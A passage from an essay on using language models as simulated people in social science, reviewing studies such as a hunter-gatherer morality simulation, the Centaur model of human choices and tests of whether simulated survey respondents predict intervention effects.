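- their personal and evolutionary history;
- their society and culture;
- the institutions they rely on, as a judge relies on laws, precedents and juries.

Kugele and colleagues illustrate the first requirement with a pocket watch. After watching it for a few hours, a programmer could write a digital copy whose hands moved exactly as the original's do. But the programmer couldn't use the copy to find out what happens if someone tightens the hairspring, and the copy would never run down. A simulated society that had only learned to reproduce past behaviour might fail in the same way, and the same worry applies to simulations run on language models. White needs predictions about unprecedented situations, where such a failure would be most dangerous.

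Their standard may be too strict for many simulations, because a model can demonstrate a possible mechanism without resembling people in every respect. Schelling's model shows how mild preferences could produce segregation, although its residents have no bodies, culture or courts. But advice about preventing a war requires more than a possible mechanism, because a government would be relying on the simulation to be right about particular people at a particular time. Those people could also learn of the prediction and change their behaviour.

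White's proposal could be tested on a smaller scale with past crises. Modellers could build a realistic simulation using only what people knew before each crisis, fix all its settings, and use it to predict which agreements would hold. They would also need to give a much simpler model the same information. Historians know the outcomes, so the modellers would need to choose crises they hadn't studied, or let someone else choose them after they had finished building. If the realistic simulation predicted no better than the simple one, governments would have little reason to pay for its extra psychological detail.

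## Can language models supply the people in a social simulation?

A language model seems to offer social scientists realistic agents without their having to choose a psychological theory and find values for its parameters. Because the model has learned from human writing, a modeller can describe a person in a paragraph and have it generate that person's behaviour. This could provide the psychological detail of an EROS model with little more work than a KISS model takes. But the modeller still has to check whether real people would behave the same way.

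### From a description to an action

The threshold model of the hospital ward represented each nurse as a single number, whereas a simulation run on a language model represents her as text, perhaps describing a tired 52-year-old who dislikes being told how to do her job. A harness like the care robot's puts this text into a prompt with her memories, the present situation and a list of possible actions. The model might reply that she asks the patient why he doesn't want his pill. The harness checks that this is possible, updates the state of the ward and adds the event to the memory of everyone who saw it. It then prompts for the next nurse's action, often using the same model for everyone in the simulation.

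A language model can play the nurse without the modeller having to write a rule for what she does when a patient bursts into tears or a colleague makes fun of her. An argument can also change her mind, which it couldn't do if a threshold determined her behaviour. But the modeller no longer knows what rule she follows. If the whole ward stops asking, the cause could be the other nurses' behaviour, a phrase in the prompt, or the stories about hospitals in the model's training text.

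### Moral types in a hunter-gatherer band

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, used this method to study how morality could have evolved when natural selection seems to favour self-interest. Their agents, called MoRE, live in a simulated band of prehistoric hunter-gatherers. Each agent's prompt assigns it one of four moral types, based on Peter Singer's idea of an expanding circle of concern:

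- *Selfish* agents want a long life and many children, but help nobody, including those children.
- *Kin-focused* agents care for their relatives and may rob or kill anyone else.
- *Reciprocal* agents also care for outsiders who would do the same for them.
- *Universal* agents care about everyone and never rob or fight, even when someone has harmed them.

A perception module gives the agent information about the plants, the prey, the other agents and the last 15 steps. A second module keeps notes on each animal the agent has hunted and each agent it has dealt with, and forms judgements about them. A planning module picks the next actions, and a reflection module checks the draft decision against the facts and the agent's moral type. The language model does much of this by filling in a long form at every step.

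Agents have at most 40 health points and die when they run out or grow too old. Eating a plant safely provides 3 points. A prey animal provides about 13, but each attack uses 1 point, the hunter loses 4 more if it fails, and a quick kill usually takes about four hunters. Whoever strikes the last blow gets all the food and decides whether to share it. Agents can also talk, give points away, fight, rob and reproduce. Having a child uses 10 points, and the child starts with only 3 and inherits its parent's moral type.

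Each run began with two agents of each type. In the baseline, food was plentiful, agents could see one another's types, and they had two rounds of talking and sharing before each round of hunting. Each other setting changed one of these conditions. The table shows the number of runs in which each type had at least one living member at step 80.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
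|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| One round of talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

The totals fit Zhou and colleagues' main conclusion, that cooperation drives survival, but the counts don't fully support some of their other claims. They describe selfishness as strongly disfavoured in every setting, but in the baseline selfish agents survived as often as reciprocal ones. They propose that universal agents do best when others are hard to judge, because nobody can misread unconditional kindness. The runs with hidden types support this, but when agents had less time to talk, reciprocal agents survived in more runs than universal ones. Scarce food and less talk produced identical counts, although Zhou and colleagues explain the two results by different mechanisms.

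Four runs per setting are too few to test such explanations. One of the largest contrasts in the table is between kin-focused agents in the baseline (six of eight runs) and with scarce food (none of four). If the amount of food made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Each type has only two founders, so a few unlucky hunts can end a line.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the baseline with two other language models, and kin-focused agents again did best. So the result doesn't depend on one company's model, although all three were probably trained on much of the same text.

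### Prompts, training text or selection?

Zhou and colleagues accept that individual agents are following instructions, and they treat only how each type fares as emergent. But the instructions may largely determine that too. Selfish agents must neglect their own children, who start with 3 health points, so their lines may die out from this neglect rather than from a failure to cooperate with strangers. Kin-focused agents can treat strangers just as badly, yet they did best in the baseline.

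On the form they fill in, agents also state whether the last hunter shared the food fairly or was a free rider. The form includes an instruction to start planning retaliation if he still hasn't shared after three steps, so an agent that punishes a greedy hunter has not discovered punishment for itself.

Training text is another possible source, since the model has probably learned from textbooks on the evolution of cooperation and from many stories in which betrayal ends badly for the traitor. In the runs with scarce food, selfish agents sometimes attacked one another as dangerous competitors. They may have been responding to hunger, or the model may have been playing the villain described in the prompt.

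Several control runs would help to separate these influences:

| Control run | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Give every agent the same prompt and one of four meaningless labels | How often a line dies out by chance |
| Keep the moral types, but make hunting alone pay better than hunting together | Whether cooperative types survive because cooperation pays |
| Keep the pay-offs, but turn the agents into machines that share battery charge, and remove the moral vocabulary | Whether survival depends on familiar words and stories |
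| Replace the language model with a few scripted rules for each type | Whether the language model affects who survives |

Changing the pay-offs is the most direct test. If cooperative types still prevailed when cooperation no longer gave them an advantage, the simulated pressures could not be the reason. The scripted agents test whether language models are needed. If scripted agents produced the same survivors, a simulation using much less computation would have been enough.

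Zhou and colleagues removed modules and reworded prompts to test whether agents kept to their types. Another model, GPT-5, inferred an agent's type from its behaviour with 89% accuracy, which fell to 67% when the agents had no cognitive modules. The modules evidently make agents follow their instructions more closely, but people are much less consistent. Watts wanted a model of human virtue to reproduce the gap between people's values and their conduct, and an agent that checks every decision against its moral type lacks that gap.

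Control runs have overturned some findings from other simulations. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audits 576 simulations run on language models and reproduces five. In one of the five, where agents spread fake news, the original prompt instructed them to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe what fits one's existing opinions. Without that instruction, the share who believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. It is legitimate to build a known human bias into an agent, as EROS modellers do, but it is a mistake to present the effects of that bias as something the agents came up with themselves.

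Another of the five simulations had seemed to confirm the theory that people settle into stable patterns of friends and enemies. Some agents cited the theory by name when deciding whom to befriend. When agents had to work out one another's loyalties from conversation, the share of groups that fitted the theory fell from 61% to 34%. But in a simulation of how social networks grow, a few agents still gained far more friends than the rest after the redesign.

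Six recent language models could identify the experiment from its instructions in 65% of cases. Older models did so in 51% of cases in a smaller pilot, so more capable models may be worse experimental subjects, though the two samples differ. In the audit, language models used as judges also classified about half of the prompts as steering the agents too much, but they agreed only moderately with human judges.

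### When one word changes the meaning

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason for doubt. A language model learns from sequences of tokens, so Schröder and colleagues expect it to respond well to text that resembles its training text. But two sentences can share nearly all their words and mean very different things. A psychologist testing a new experiment needs simulated participants who respond to its meaning, and Schröder and colleagues see no reason to expect that from a model trained this way.

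Schröder and colleagues tested this on moral judgements, where the evidence for simulation had looked especially good. In earlier research, GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 scenarios had correlated at 0.95 with human ratings. The team changed a few words, or even a single letter, in 30 of those scenarios. For example, someone who had cut off an elder's beard to shame him now cut it off to shave him. They had 374 people rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four language models rated both versions. One was Centaur, a version of Llama that other researchers had trained on the results of psychology experiments.

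| Rater | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

On average, people rated working for the release of wrongfully convicted prisoners at 2.6, and at −1.35 when the prisoners were rightfully convicted. GPT-4o-mini's ratings were 3.86 and 3.81.

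The evidence against Llama and Centaur is weaker than that against the two GPT models. Llama and Centaur rated the old and new versions more similarly than people did, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A separate test did find that rewording affected their ratings differently from people's. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini are also much less capable than current models, whose ratings would probably reflect more of the changes.

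A model that read scenarios more carefully would not necessarily simulate people better, though. The human participants gave a favourable average rating of 1.76 to helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection. Presumably many of them read it as helping him across. A model that accounted for the danger would judge the case better, but its rating would be a less accurate simulation of theirs.

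Schröder and colleagues' theoretical argument is too strong if it means that language models respond only to wording, because the models also learn some organised moral concepts. But it explains why a nearly perfect correlation on familiar scenarios is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones.

### Predicting the next choice and behaving like a person

Centaur is the most ambitious attempt to overcome this problem with human data. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) converted into text 160 psychology experiments containing more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice from the instructions and the preceding events in the experiment. The paper was published in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

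They measured its success on people left out of the training by averaging

−log p,

where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person actually made. Lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of about 64%, and 0.56 to about 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also did better than a specialised model when a familiar task had a new cover story, with magic carpets instead of spaceships, and when a choice between two options became a choice among three.

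Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, replied that predicting a person's next choice is different from behaving like that person. Suppose one of two buttons usually pays out, and halfway through 100 rounds the other becomes the better one. If a player switches once, a program that always predicts a repeat of her last choice will be wrong once in 99 predictions. If the same program plays by itself, it will never switch, because it always repeats its own last choice.

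Social simulations need agents that can act on their own, because each agent's actions become part of every agent's history. When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur generate its own choices in a task like this, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs not at all. They compared it here with a simple learning model, not with people. In another task, they used human data and found that Centaur did not explore more when it had more rounds left to use what it learned. Binz and colleagues had reported humanlike exploration in the same kind of task, so the two groups disagree about whether Centaur behaves like people even in familiar kinds of task.

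Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mental mechanisms. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that Centaur reproduces the human mixture of model-free and model-based choices without an explicit mechanism for model-based evaluation. These are good reasons not to treat Centaur as a rival to CLARION, but a simulator can be useful without explaining anything. Namazova and colleagues make this point themselves, citing AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes without modelling how proteins fold.

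Some critics also suspected that models like Centaur just continue the pattern of a person's earlier choices. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) tested this by training fourteen smaller models on the same data and then hiding parts of the prompts. Hiding what the participants saw and what feedback they received removed about 76% of the information the models had learned. The models were therefore using the content of the experiments as well as the record of choices.

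On familiar experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match a 70-billion-parameter reproduction of Centaur. But on 18 experiments from outside the training data, only three of the fourteen trained models beat the best model without such training. Oh and Gobet conclude that these models reliably estimate how predictable people are in the kinds of experiment used for training, but that nobody has validated them for other kinds. They also trained base models, because other researchers had found that post-training makes a model's behaviour less like people's. Zhou and colleagues' hunter-gatherers, however, ran on GPT-5-mini, a post-trained model.

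### Matching answers and predicting effects

Defenders of simulated populations can point to successful predictions on new material. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4 simulated 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85 to 0.94, and the study also checked experiments that had not been published. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-3, trained on text from before November 2019, reproduced the differences between American parties over COVID-19 policy in 84% of cases. The answers could not have been in its training data, so language models can sometimes predict opinions about events that happened after that data was collected. However, these opinions may have been easier to predict than most because they followed older disagreements about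 government and personal freedom.

Other studies are less encouraging. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites evidence that simulated respondents misrepresent differences between groups and change their answers when the options appear in a different order.

Researchers often validate a simulated population by checking whether its answers resemble people's. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) tests whether a simulation that passes this check also predicts an intervention's effects. It uses an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries, some of whom received one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change. Three small language models simulated each participant.

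On a scale of 0 to 100, the language models' simulated answers differed from the real ones by about 25 points on average, compared with about 23 for two ordinary regressions fitted to human data. The gap was larger for the average effects of the interventions, where the language models' estimates were off by about 9 points and the regressions' by just over 4. Across countries, the correlation between the error in answers and the error in effects was only 0.10.

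A little algebra shows how this can happen. Let Y₀ be people's average answer without the intervention and Y₁ their average with it, and let e₀ and e₁ be the simulation's errors in those averages. The error in the predicted effect is then

[(Y₁ + e₁) − (Y₀ + e₀)] − (Y₁ − Y₀) = e₁ − e₀.

Suppose a training course raises nurses' willingness to ask about refusals from 60 to 62. A simulation that gives 61 both with and without the course is off by only one point each time, but it predicts that the course has no effect. If it instead gives 50 without the course and 52 with it, it is off by ten points each time but predicts the effect exactly, because equal errors cancel. A good match to people who have not taken the course shows only that e₀, the error without the course, is small. The predicted effect also depends on e₁, the error with the course.

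When Li and Ji gave the models examples of similar people's answers, the simulated answers came closer to the real ones, but the predicted effects got worse in eight of nine comparisons. For climate-friendly actions, one model's error rose from about 8 points to 44. When another prompt told the models to reason through a psychological theory that connects values, beliefs and norms, the predicted effects improved in eight of nine comparisons, although the match to individual answers did not consistently improve. This is some support for the EROS view that psychological theory helps, even when it is only part of a prompt.

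The same prompt also exaggerated the link between belief and action. Among real participants, belief in climate change correlated with action at just 0.11. Among people simulated by GPT-4o-mini, the correlation was 0.39 with the ordinary prompt and 0.75 when the prompt included the theory. Making people act on their beliefs far more consistently than they really do is a serious fault in any simulation of moral behaviour. Stronger models might do better, but researchers would have to show this for effects on conduct as well as for answers to questions.

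*Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) defends Centaur and similar simulators, provided that researchers keep calibrating them against new human data. The data can justify a prediction about new conditions only if they include the kind of change being predicted. Researchers could fix the model and its prompts, publish the predicted effects, and only then run the experiment on people. They should also compare the language model's predictions with those of a simple statistical model and a few scripted agents. A test of a social simulation would have to let the agents interact, because small errors in individual agents can accumulate as they respond to one another.

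Nobody can run such an experiment on prehistoric hunter-gatherers, and Zhou and colleagues present their results as a source of hypotheses. But groups of living people could play the same hunting game for money, with players' past conduct visible in some games and hidden in others. If the simulation correctly predicted how hiding past conduct changed who shared and who prospered, its account of moral judgement would become more credible. Applying that account to early humans would still require evidence that they faced similar pressures and responded to them as modern players do.
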